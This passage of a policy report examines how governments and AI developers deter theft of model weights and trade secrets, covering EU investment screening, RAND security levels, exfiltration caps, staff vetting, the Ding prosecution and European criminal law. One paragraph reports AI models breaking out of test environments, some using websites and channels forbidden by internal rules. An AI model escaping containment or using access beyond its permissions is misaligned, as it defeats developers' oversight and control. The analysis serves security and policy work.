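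Uncertainty about which deals need screening adds to the cost. Outside Sweden, whose unusually broad rules distort the totals, 35 per cent of the cases in 2025 did not need formal screening, and A&O Shearman's *FDI Screening Reaches EU-wide Coverage As Cooperation Activity Hits Record High* (2026) suggests that many investors filed as a precaution. The revised regulation also lets governments review some deals up to five years after they close, and this will probably make investors file even more often, according to Mondaq's *Shaping Investments Into EU Strategic Sectors*. Law firms earn fees from these filings and have no reason to play down the risk of missing one, but their reading of the rules seems right.

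However, much of the money needs no approval under the EU rules, which do not cover purely financial stakes or EU investors that are not under foreign control. When the French developer Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, €1.3 billion came from ASML, a Dutch company.

The Commission's figures cannot settle the matter because they group AI with the rest of information technology and leave out investors whom the rules deterred from making an offer. The objection is a strong argument against examining every start-up that builds on someone else's model, but a weak one for letting a state-controlled fund buy into a leading developer. Clearer guidance on which AI companies the rules cover would help. The Dutch authority also gives informal opinions on whether a deal falls under the law (16 in 2025), though an investor in a hurry may prefer to file at once rather than wait for an opinion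 and then a decision.

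## Security inside AI companies

Investment screening works only on buyers who have to ask permission. AI companies depend mainly on their own security to stop dishonest employees and hackers. This is deterrence by denial, because good security lowers p, the chance that a theft succeeds, and raises C, the cost of attempting it. Unlike sanctions and prosecutions, it works even when nobody identifies the thief.

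No company can make theft impossible, and a state that wants a leading AI model will spend far more to steal it than a criminal would.

### Five levels and five attackers

Security specialists now mostly use the terms RAND introduced in its 2024 report on model weights. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, RAND found 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights. It estimated which of them each of five classes of attacker could carry out and defined a security level to match each class.

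| Level | Attackers the company could probably stop | Their resources, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
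| 5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The same intelligence service can pose a level 4 or level 5 threat, depending on how badly its government wants the model. A developer therefore needs better security as its models become more valuable, even if its enemies stay the same. State hackers also often get in with ordinary methods such as stolen passwords, so level 3 security would stop some of them.

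RAND's security levels suit model weights because weights are files that a company can lock up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the levels to training methods, which are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. They found 44 ways to steal a method and proposed five levels of protection for the same five classes of attacker. They describe what each level would probably require and leave developers and governments to decide which methods deserve which level.

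*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for level 5, the top level, written on behalf of a non-profit task force. The design puts every computer that handles the weights in a sealed enclave inside a single building, on a network with no outside connection. Shielding blocks the equipment's electromagnetic emissions, and nobody may be inside alone. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed but did not necessarily endorse the result.

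The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach level 5 within six months of deciding to. It started with buildings and chips because they take years to change. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely partly on the computer around them to keep a model's weights isolated, and chipmakers do not promise that this protection will withstand someone with physical access.

### What developers claim and who has checked

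When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it made one of the more specific public claims about security. It said it had introduced more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights, mainly to stop sophisticated thieves who do not work for a state. The company said its claim did not cover states that specifically target it or the most capable insiders. That is roughly RAND's level 3 without protection against the best-placed insiders.

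Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses RAND's security levels to recommend how well developers should protect models with certain dangerous abilities. These recommendations are for future models and do not mean that Google DeepMind already meets those levels. No leading developer has publicly claimed to meet level 5, which is consistent with the task force's dates.

The security measures that AI companies describe publicly are self-reported. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares a draft of the EU's code with the commitments and practices that leading companies had adopted voluntarily. This comparison can show which commitments a company has not made, but not whether it keeps the ones it has. Several developers also hold certificates for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security.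 Its auditors check whether a company manages its risks systematically, but they do not try to steal a model as a foreign intelligence service would.

etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German news site Heise, describes AI models breaking out of their test environments in summer 2026. Among them were OpenAI models that used websites and communication channels forbidden by internal rules. The environments did not store the weights of leading models, so the incidents are not evidence that anyone could have taken those weights. But a company that can't keep its own software inside a closed environment has reason to doubt that it could stop a skilled intruder from sending data out.

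### A limit on outgoing data

An intruder who reaches the weights still has to send them out. The time this takes is

T = 8 × P × b / R

where P is the number of parameters (the individual weights), b the number of bytes that store each one, and R the speed of the connection in bits per second. The 8 converts bytes into bits. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each is one terabyte. At 100 megabits a second, an ordinary speed for an office, it leaves in 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. An intruder could start on a Saturday morning and finish before anyone came to work on Monday.

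If a company lets no more than 10 gigabytes a day leave the building where it keeps its model weights, a one-terabyte weights file would take 100 days to get out. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing data in this way. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if an intruder has taken over the software undetected.

A delay of 100 days is enough only if the company finds the intruders within that time. UNC6508, the group that broke into a medical university, stayed for 26 months, long enough to take the model file almost eight times at that rate. A cap of one gigabyte a day would stretch the theft to 1,000 days. The model would be badly out of date by then, so a low enough cap also reduces V, the value of what the thieves take.

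A thief can halve the time needed to copy a model out by storing each parameter in half a byte instead of one, though this usually makes the model somewhat worse. He can save more time if the developer runs the model in several places. If it runs in 20 data centres, each with its own 10-gigabyte cap, a thief with access to all of them can take a different twentieth of the file from each and finish in five days. To prevent this, the company has to set one cap for all its copies together.

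The cap also covers the company's own traffic. A token of text takes about four bytes, so 10 gigabytes a day is about 2.5 billion tokens, or 1.25 million answers of 2,000 tokens. That is enough for a model that only the company's researchers use, but far too little for a popular chatbot. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's hidden reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, which uses less of the cap and also gives less information to anyone trying to copy the model through its answers.

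These measures don't protect small files. If each of the 2,425 pages in Ding's trade-secret documents took 100 kilobytes, together they would use about a fortieth of one day's allowance. A limit on network traffic also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk. In *Security*, a talk published by the American research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers still sometimes had model weights on their laptops, although she expected developers to confine the weights to data centres.

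### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code, drafted by independent experts, that sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, so it must show that it complies in another way.

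The code's security chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a developer to first define the attackers it intends to stop. These must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The chapter does not name states, so a developer must include them only if it expects them to attack. A leading developer could hardly claim not to expect this now that Google, which signed the code, has reported spies targeting AI models. But the code sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer can list states among its expected attackers and still plan to stop only their routine operations.

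The developer then has to adopt a list of measures, or others that achieve the same purpose. It must keep a register of every copy of the weights, encrypt them, limit who can reach them, check those people's backgrounds and make the weights harder to extract, for instance by limiting output. It must also tell the AI Office, the Commission's unit for the AI Act, how these measures meet its goal and how closely they match outside guidance, such as RAND's report, which the chapter cites as an example. RAND's levels have therefore become a reference point for European regulators, although no EU law requires developers to meet any of them.

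The code requires signatories to get regular outside security reviews only if their own expertise is inadequate, and each company judges that for itself. It also exempts any model less capable than one that anyone can download. This makes sense for a general-purpose model, since a thief could get a better one for free, but a model that is weaker overall may still be the best at a particular task, such as chip design.

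The security measures mostly aim to protect unreleased weights. General precautions such as strong passwords also protect documents, but a company that followed all the measures could still lose its training methods to an employee who remembered them. The chapter does not mention chip and data-centre designs, which were in the documents Ding took from Google.

Signatories must tell the AI Office within five days about a serious breach involving their models, including the theft of weights. This could make thefts easier to detect across the industry because someone outside the company would know about them, although the AI Office does not have to publish the reports.

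### The Commission's first questions

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in dealings with the AI Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, which is probably wrong because the press reported them on 26 August.

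Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, explained in Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* why the Commission had asked AI developers about their security practices. The Commission mainly wanted to know how developers prevent people, or AI itself, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with security advice from outsiders.

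Virkkunen confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions but did not say which ones. She said the Commission had not written to every developer because it was already in close contact with some. Euractiv and Mondaq report that more than 30 companies received separate requests about copyright, but the Arabic news site Arab48 links the 30 companies to security instead. Arab48 adds that Chinese firms were among the recipients and that the Commission was reviewing the replies in October. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that by then the Commission was also pressing OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by AI systems.

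A company's reply to the European Commission is still a self-report, but the company can be fined if the reply is false. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for not answering. A developer that breaches the AI Act can be fined up to 3 per cent of its annual turnover.

RAND has also studied how regulators enforce security in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries, and found that a working system needs capable institutions, clear requirements, verification and penalties. The EU has penalties and fairly clear requirements, but verification is its weak point. It uses questionnaires, and so far there has been no known inspection of a developer's defences against theft. The Commission is building secure environments in which to test leading models itself, etailment reports. Those tests would mainly show what a model can do, and the environments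 would give thieves another target, as would the AI Office's files on how each developer protects its weights.

Whistleblowers may prove more useful, as they did after the 2023 theft from OpenAI's internal forum. The EU's AI Office has opened a reporting channel for them.

### What security costs

AI companies have an incentive to spend too little on security. *AI Security Priorities* explains that each additional layer of security costs much more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to the rest of society. If a foreign army obtains a stolen model, the public bears most of the consequences beyond the developer's lost sales.

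The main drawback is probably slower research. Under the draft standard for level 5, researchers could not write and run code interactively on the machines that hold the weights, and would have to get every program tested and signed first. Large transfers between buildings would have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the disk requirement may make it impossible to train one model across several sites, and list this as an open question.

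At the rate of progress that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reported, a developer whose research slows by 10 per cent would, after a year, need about 11 per cent more computing power than a competitor that had not slowed down. That would add about $22 million to a training run that cost $200 million. A company that feared losing its lead might willingly pay this, but it would have to do so every year to guard against a theft that might never happen, while its competitors perhaps paid nothing. A rule that binds all leading developers would remove that disadvantage, at least relative to competitors that also have to obey it.

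Security also gets in the way of safety research. Outside evaluators want deep access to a model to find dangerous abilities, and every person with that access is another possible source of leaks. The Commission's requests covered both subjects, and a developer could honestly reply that improving one makes the other harder.

### Vetting staff

The code requires background checks on anyone who has access to unreleased weights or might reasonably get it. The draft standard for level 5 is much stricter and sorts jobs into five tiers. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one Americans complete for a security clearance, and the company repeats the screening every 18 months in the lowest tier and every 13 months in the highest. From the middle tier up, staff report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Staff in higher tiers also give notice of travel, and those in charge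 of the weights accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the company.

Ding would probably have passed a background check when Google hired him in 2019, a year before he began exchanging messages with a recruiter. Rules on travel and second jobs would have applied to him later, but they depend on employees answering honestly, and Ding gave Google's investigator false answers. Monitoring employees' network activity and building access would have worked better than questioning them, though in Germany an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce software that can monitor staff.

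A company worried about theft may avoid hiring people from China. Just Security reports that American officials had floated barring foreign employees of AI developers from the most advanced models, and that industry opposition kept the idea out of an executive order in June 2026. Either policy would shut out many leading researchers. MacroPolo, an American research group, estimated from 2022 data that slightly more of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China than in the United States.

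A person's origin is also a poor guide to whether they will steal. The TSMC engineers who passed secrets to a Japanese supplier's subsidiary were stealing from a company in their own country. Screening by nationality would not catch the North Koreans in remote jobs either, because they falsify their nationality. Nearly everyone such a rule excluded would be honest, and some of them would take their skills to a competitor, possibly in China.

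EU law forbids employers to discriminate by racial or ethnic origin, and generally by nationality between EU citizens. The 2000 directive on racial equality does not cover different treatment based on nationality, so a company might lawfully refuse a Chinese citizen access to its model weights. A court could still find that the refusal was a cover for ethnic discrimination. A company could not use the nationality exception to justify distrusting a Dutch engineer because her parents were born in Shanghai.

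### What a government can add

Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting inherently limited and think companies may need a government's help to vet well enough for level 5. In Europe, companies need that help even at lower levels, because EU data-protection law lets them process criminal records only under official control or where a specific law allows it.

Member States already have ways to screen people for sensitive jobs. A Dutch employer can ask an applicant for a certificate of conduct, which the justice ministry's screening agency issues after checking criminal records. For jobs that ministers designate as sensitive to national security, some of them in private companies, the AIVD investigates the candidate. Ministers probably wouldn't need a new law to designate the small number of jobs that give access to a leading model's weights or to chipmaking secrets. A candidate rejected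 by the AIVD can appeal to a court, which is more protection than an applicant has when a company quietly rejects him because of his nationality.

A company also cannot buy secret intelligence like that behind MI5's alert about the institute that funded academics. Warnings based on such intelligence often come late or leave out the details a company most needs, because a precise warning can expose the source.

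National response teams can also help to remove hackers. The EU's 2022 directive on network security entitles companies in listed sectors to ask for this help. The list includes cloud providers and data centres but not AI developers as such, so a developer that rents its computers may get help only through the company it rents them from.

*AI Security Priorities* argues that only a government can provide what level 5 requires, such as counterintelligence support and sites isolated from the outside world. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to get the United States to that level. The US government has started on a smaller scale. According to Just Security, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 told the Pentagon, the energy department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, including offering help with vetting staff.

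European governments would get less from copying the American programme, because Europe's most valuable secrets are in chipmaking, and large numbers of engineers and suppliers use them every day. A company can't keep those secrets in one building and cap the data that leaves it. It can use warnings about particular recruiters or suppliers, and background checks on the people with the most access.

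## Criminal prosecution

When a company's defences fail, its government can still prosecute the thief. The threat of prison can raise C in the inequality from the first section, because if engineers fear it, fewer will volunteer and a foreign recruiter will have to pay the rest more. The threat does not directly add to S, because the penalty falls on the thief and not on the state that hoped to benefit.

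### What American prosecutors must prove

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two federal offences. Both require prosecutors to show that the defendant knowingly took, copied or received a trade secret without permission. They differ mainly in whom the defendant meant to help. The maximum penalties below are for each count against an individual and come from Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

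| | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the thief means to benefit | Anyone except the owner | A foreign government, its agents or an organisation it controls |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Any |
| Harm to the owner | Thief must intend or expect it | Not required |
| Prison | 10 years | 15 years |
| Fine | $250,000 | $5 million |

The more serious offence, economic espionage, is easier to prove in some respects. Judge Chhabria refused to dismiss the case against Ding, the former Google engineer, and wrote that the benefit to a foreign government could be reputational, strategic or tactical, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). He also held that the thief need not have handed anything over.

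The law also covers theft for some companies, not only for foreign governments themselves. The Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court that covers California, includes any company that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors. Stealing for a state-owned chipmaker is therefore economic espionage, while stealing for a private company qualifies only if the thief also intends or knows that the theft will benefit the state.

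Courts have disagreed about whether a foreign government must be behind the theft. The Ninth Circuit's commentary suggests using its jury instruction where there is evidence of intelligence activity that a foreign government sponsored or coordinated. In *U.S. v. Zheng* (2024), the Second Circuit, an appeals court in New York, held that prosecutors need not prove any such activity. It upheld the conviction of Xiaoqing Zheng, a General Electric engineer who had hidden turbine files inside a digital photograph of a sunset. Chhabria read the law the same way in Ding's case.

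A defendant can be convicted of attempting or conspiring to steal a trade secret even if the material was not a real trade secret, as long as they reasonably believed it was. Investigators can therefore use harmless documents to catch a spy, as they did with Xu Yanjun, the Chinese intelligence officer who targeted GE Aviation.

### Why the espionage case against Ding failed

Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of theft. In February 2025 they replaced these with fourteen counts, one of theft and one of espionage for each of seven categories of trade secrets.

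Chhabria had doubts about the espionage counts from the start. He let them go to trial because an internal memo showed that Ding's company was marketing itself to public universities and city governments. But he called it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit China and not just himself. At a hearing that April, he said he couldn't "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

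In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts. The conviction, which an FBI official called the first for economic espionage involving AI, lasted less than seven months.

The espionage convictions failed because of timing. Prosecutors had told the jury that the uploads were the theft, and the last upload was in April 2023, months before Ding began dealing with Chinese state bodies. To convict, the jury had to infer what he intended in April from what he did in the autumn, which Chhabria called a "real stretch" at a hearing in June.

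In December 2023, when Ding was already seeking state support, he downloaded the files from his cloud account to his own laptop. Prosecutors argued after the trial that the download was part of one continuing crime. Chhabria replied that the theft was complete by April and that prosecutors had never told the jury the download was a theft. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said prosecutors could have fixed the problem "with a few sentences", Courthouse News reported.

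On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of espionage. He found that no rational jury could have concluded beyond a reasonable doubt that Ding knew or intended, when he uploaded the files, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Adams and Brown (2026) conclude in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that timing, and even a defendant's ineptitude, can undermine proof of intent.

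The espionage charge would have had a better chance if prosecutors had built it around the December download, because the evidence of intent would have dated from the time of the crime. Chhabria had also accepted in 2025 that selling services to government bodies could count as benefiting a state. But he might still have acquitted Ding, because he said in August that nothing at trial showed Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in the Chinese government. An engineer who hopes to win government contracts is much harder to convict of espionage than one who takes orders from an intelligence officer.

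Ding is appealing against his theft convictions. Prosecutors can appeal against the acquittal because a higher court could restore the jury's verdict without a second trial. When the ruling came out, the Justice Department had not said whether it would appeal. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that the standard is demanding, though the appeal judges would ask only whether a rational jury could have convicted, not whether they themselves would have.

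### Twelve months less a day

The seven theft counts carried a theoretical maximum of 70 years in prison. *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (Atkins, 2026) reports that prosecutors asked for nearly six years, and the defence for three months of home confinement. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Ding was also fined, but reports differ on the amount. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, citing the broadcaster KQED, gives it as $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500.

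The sentence was about twice the top of the standard range of zero to six months, NDTV Profit reports, though it looks lenient next to the prosecutors' request. Federal sentencing guidelines raise the range steeply as the victim's loss grows, so a range this low suggests that the court found almost no measurable loss. Google still had its designs, and nobody had shown that a competitor used them. Measurable losses from stolen AI technology will often be small when the police act in time, since a copied design does little damage until someone builds from it.

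Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his August ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. He later called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Both descriptions can be accurate if the copying was systematic but the plans for using the files were not.

The missing day probably matters to Ding, a Chinese citizen with permanent residence in the United States. Under immigration law, a theft sentence of a year or more usually makes deportation almost unavoidable. His lawyers argued that he already faced possible removal and would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company, and that this was enough to deter others. These consequences may deter an engineer who wants to stay in California, but they are a much weaker deterrent to one who, like Ding, already has a ticket to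 Beijing.

Other American sentences for trade-secret theft vary widely. Anthony Levandowski, who took files from Google's self-driving car project, got 18 months in 2020 after pleading guilty to one count, and President Trump pardoned him before he went to prison. Chenguang Gong, who copied more than 3,600 files from a Los Angeles-area company developing military sensors, got 46 months on one count, according to the Justice Department. In Taiwan, the former TSMC engineer Chen Li-ming got ten years.

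### European law

The EU has no criminal law of its own against stealing trade secrets. Its 2016 directive requires Member States to let the owner of a stolen secret sue. A court can award damages, order the thief to stop using the secret, and ban the import or sale of products that benefit significantly from it. The ban works even against a foreign company with no property in Europe, provided it wants European customers. Damages are less useful because the thief often can't pay. For example, ASML had little prospect of collecting its $845 million award from XTAL, which was bankrupt.

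A company that sues has to find evidence without police powers to search homes and seize computers, which makes criminal law important. EU treaties leave most criminal law to national governments, but the EU can set minimum definitions and penalties for listed cross-border crimes. The list includes computer crime, so hacking is an offence throughout the EU, but it does not include espionage. Governments can extend the list by unanimous vote with the European Parliament's consent, as they did in 2022 for violations of EU sanctions, and could do the same for theft on behalf of a foreign state. The EU can also set minimum criminal rules where it has already harmonised national law, as it did for market abuse, if its policy would not work without them. Because the 2016 directive harmonised civil law on trade secrets, this route might let the EU criminalise their theft by qualified majority.

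The Netherlands widened its espionage law on 15 May 2025. Until then, the law mainly protected state secrets, which few technology companies hold, and an employee who disclosed his employer's secrets faced at most six months in prison. It is now also a crime to act for a foreign power, or to give it information or goods, while knowing that this endangers certain national interests, including the security of the state, vital infrastructure and the exclusivity of advanced technology. The maximum sentence is eight years, or twelve if someone dies. Prosecutors do not have to show that the material was a state secret or a trade secret.

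In the best-known arrests since then, Dutch police detained two 17-year-olds in September 2025 on suspicion of state-sponsored interference unrelated to technology theft. The two had allegedly carried a wireless network detector past Europol and other offices in The Hague for pro-Russian hackers. Prosecutors could not bring the new charge against the Russian engineer who had worked for ASML and NXP, because his offences came before the law took effect, so they relied on sanctions law.

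Germany punishes theft of trade secrets with up to three years in prison, or five if the thief uses the secret abroad or passes it on knowing it will be used there. A separate offence, working for a foreign intelligence service against Germany, carries up to five years, or ten in serious cases, and covers information that is not secret. In 2022 a Munich court convicted a Russian researcher at the University of Augsburg of this offence and gave him a one-year suspended sentence. He had taken €2,500 from a Russian intelligence officer for information on aerospace research. In January 2025 federal prosecutors charged three Germans with obtaining militarily useful technology for China's Ministry of State Security and exporting a special laser without a licence. The Chinese government rejected the accusation.

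French law comes closest to covering a case like Ding's. It punishes anyone who gives a foreign power or company information whose use could harm France's fundamental interests, which include essential parts of the country's scientific and economic potential. The maximum sentence is 15 years, or ten for someone who only collects the information in order to deliver it. A prosecutor would need to prove that the technology mattered to the nation, but not that the company had any link to a government.

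| | Must the thief serve a foreign state? | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| United States, theft | No | 10 years |
| United States, espionage | Yes, by intent or knowledge | 15 years |
| Netherlands, 2025 law | Yes | 8 years, 12 if someone dies |
| Germany, trade secrets | No | 3 years, 5 in some cases |
| Germany, agent offence | Yes, an intelligence service | 5 years, 10 in serious cases |
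| France, delivery abroad | No, a foreign company is enough | 15 years |

Under the Dutch law, Ding would probably have avoided conviction for espionage, as he did in California. Member States that worry about employees who steal for private companies in China would do better to copy the French approach, although its offence is vaguer because a court has to decide which technologies are essential to the nation. A published list, like Taiwan's, would give engineers fairer warning but would need frequent updates to keep up with AI.

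### Why the sponsoring state escapes

Prosecutors can usually reach only the people who carried out the theft within their country's borders. Foreign governments and their diplomats are immune from prosecution in its criminal courts. In 2019, Swedish police caught a consultant meeting a Russian diplomat in a Stockholm restaurant. The consultant, who had worked for Volvo and Scania, denied spying but was sentenced to three years in prison. The diplomat had immunity and left the country.

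China does not extradite its citizens, so officials who direct thefts from there can avoid trial by staying in the country. The five Chinese military officers whom the United States charged in 2014 have never stood trial. Xu, an officer of the Ministry of State Security, is the main exception, because he travelled to Belgium and was arrested there. An American court sentenced him to 20 years in 2022, but he went home in a prisoner exchange in 2024, after six and a half years in custody.

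State-owned companies are difficult to convict even when prosecutors can bring them to court. In 2012 the Justice Department charged Pangang, a Chinese state-owned group, with buying stolen DuPont methods for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. It was the first prosecution under the 1996 act of a company owned by the Chinese government, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026). The department had already charged Walter Liew, the Californian engineer who supplied the methods under contracts worth about $28 million, and a court sentenced him to 15 years in 2014.

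The case against his customer, Pangang, took far longer. Prosecutors could not deliver a valid summons for years because Pangang had no American office and the court would not let them serve an affiliate instead. The federal rules changed in 2016, partly in response. Pangang then claimed foreign sovereign immunity, but the Ninth Circuit rejected the claim in 2021 and again in 2025. The trial began on 7 July 2026. Six days later the Justice Department permanently dropped the charges without giving a reason. David Ryan, a lawyer quoted in Munger, Tolles & Olson's *David Ryan Quoted in MLex on DOJ’s Midtrial Dismissal* (2026), called it "highly unusual" for prosecutors to drop a case once it has reached a jury.

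The rulings on immunity will help later prosecutors because a company can now have close enough ties to the Chinese state to commit economic espionage for it without sharing its immunity. But a state-owned company can still prolong a case until witnesses and evidence are no longer available, and 14 years of litigation does little to deter a Chinese ministry.

American prosecutors also failed to convict Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed chipmaker they had accused of stealing memory-chip designs from Micron. In February 2024 a judge in San Francisco found that they had not proved the theft, according to The Star's *Chinese chip maker cleared in US criminal case* (2024). The Commerce Department had put the company on the Entity List more than five years earlier, without having to prove anything in court.

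Governments often know more than they can prove in court. An intelligence service may have intercepted the order to steal, but using the intercept as evidence would reveal how the service obtained it. Prosecutors cannot get testimony from witnesses in China or records from Chinese banks unless Beijing cooperates. Prosecution therefore works best against the employee or agent who lives in the country he steals from.

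### The China Initiative

The United States tried to make up for this by prosecuting more cases. In November 2018 Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative, which gave priority to cases of economic espionage and other threats from China. He announced the charges against Fujian Jinhua on the same day.

The department had reasons for focusing on China. It said about 80 per cent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and about 60 per cent of its trade-secret cases had some link to China. These figures count accusations and partly reflect where investigators chose to look, but selective investigation is unlikely to fully explain such high shares. China's foreign ministry called the Initiative a tool for suppressing China.

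The China Initiative soon spread beyond theft. In 2021 MIT Technology Review identified 77 of its cases and found that only about a quarter included charges under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Many of the others involved academics accused of failing to disclose Chinese funding or positions. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

Several of these cases failed. Prosecutors charged Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, with hiding ties to a Chinese university from NASA. The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted him, finding no evidence that he had intended to deceive NASA. Hu's lawyer told Times Higher Education that the FBI had been under orders to find Chinese economic espionage and had "concocted a crime where one did not exist" (*China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*). The Justice Department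 also dropped charges against five Chinese researchers accused of hiding military or government ties, after judges found that the FBI had not told some of them their rights.

Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general for national security, ended the Justice Department's China Initiative in February 2022. He said his review had found no prosecution based on bias, but that grouping the cases under China's name had contributed to a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard for prosecuting people with ties to China. The department continued to prosecute theft on China's behalf under a wider strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea.

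Suspicions of bias have continued since the Initiative ended. Ding's lawyers argued that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, but Chhabria rejected the claim (Eslinger, 2026, *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks*). European governments could face the same complaint. Neither the Dutch law nor the American one names a country, but the Initiative's critics objected mainly to how officials chose their targets.

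The Initiative may also have helped China recruit scientists, who took their expertise with them legally. Yu Xie, a sociologist at Princeton, and his colleagues estimated in 2023 that departures of Chinese-born and Chinese-American scientists from the United States rose by 75 per cent after it began, and that two-thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic and China's own recruitment efforts overlapped with the Initiative, so it can't explain the whole increase.

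## Naming the responsible state and imposing sanctions

A government that cannot put a foreign official on trial can still publicly accuse that official's government and freeze the assets of people and companies involved in the theft. Neither step requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. In the inequality from the first section, a public accusation raises q, the chance of punishment, and sanctions can raise S, the penalty.

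### From technical traces to an accusation

To attribute a break-in, investigators first look at which servers the hackers used, how they wrote their software and what hours they worked, and compare this with earlier break-ins. If enough of it matches, they treat the break-ins as the work of one group and give it a label, as Google did with UNC6508. They may still know nothing about the group's members, and this evidence can mislead. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained code that pointed to North Korea, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers. Russia denied involvement.

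The next task is to connect the group to named people and their employer. An annex to the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2019/797* (2019), the legal basis for the EU's cyber sanctions, gives reasons for each name listed. It connects two Chinese men to the hacking group APT10: Zhang Shilong through malware he developed and tested, and Gao Qiang through the servers the group used to control its malware.

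Physical evidence is better but much rarer. In April 2018 the Dutch military intelligence service caught four Russians trying to get into the Wi-Fi network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. According to the annex, two of them had passports with consecutive numbers. Dutch officials also showed a taxi receipt for a ride from a military intelligence site to a Moscow airport. Russia called the trip routine.

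Intelligence analysts then state how confident they are, seldom claiming certainty. In June 2026, President Putin objected that all European accusations of Russian hacking rest on the words "highly likely" and that nobody had proved any of them, according to *欧盟以从事网络攻击为由对与俄罗斯有关的9名个人和4家公司实施制裁* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Most attributions are indeed judgements of probability, but the public usually sees only part of the evidence because intelligence services protect their sources.

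Ministers ultimately decide whether to accuse a state publicly. An accusation warns other victims and makes later sanctions easier to justify, but it can expose a source and provoke retaliation against the country's companies. In February 2024 the Dutch intelligence services publicly blamed the Chinese state for hacking, which they had never done before. They had found malware in a defence ministry network that fewer than 50 people used for unclassified research. China denied the accusation.

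### Why each Member State decides for itself

The EU treaties leave national security to the Member States. In 2019 their governments applied that rule to cyberattacks, stating in the preamble to the decision on cyber sanctions that attributing an attack to a foreign state is a sovereign political decision that each Member State is free to make for itself.

The EU has intelligence analysts but no service that collects secrets, so it depends on what national services choose to share. A Dutch service might give an intercepted message to three trusted partners and not to the other 23 member states. Governments that haven't seen the evidence have good reason not to sign an accusation, especially if their own companies sell a great deal to the accused country.

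Joint statements tend to go only as far as the most cautious government will accept. In July 2021 the United States and Britain accused China's Ministry of State Security of being behind two hacking groups. The EU linked the same groups to intellectual property theft and espionage, but said only that they operated from Chinese territory and urged Beijing to act against them. This implied at most that the Chinese state tolerated the hackers, not that it used them. China rejected the accusations, and the EU imposed no sanctions over the hacking.

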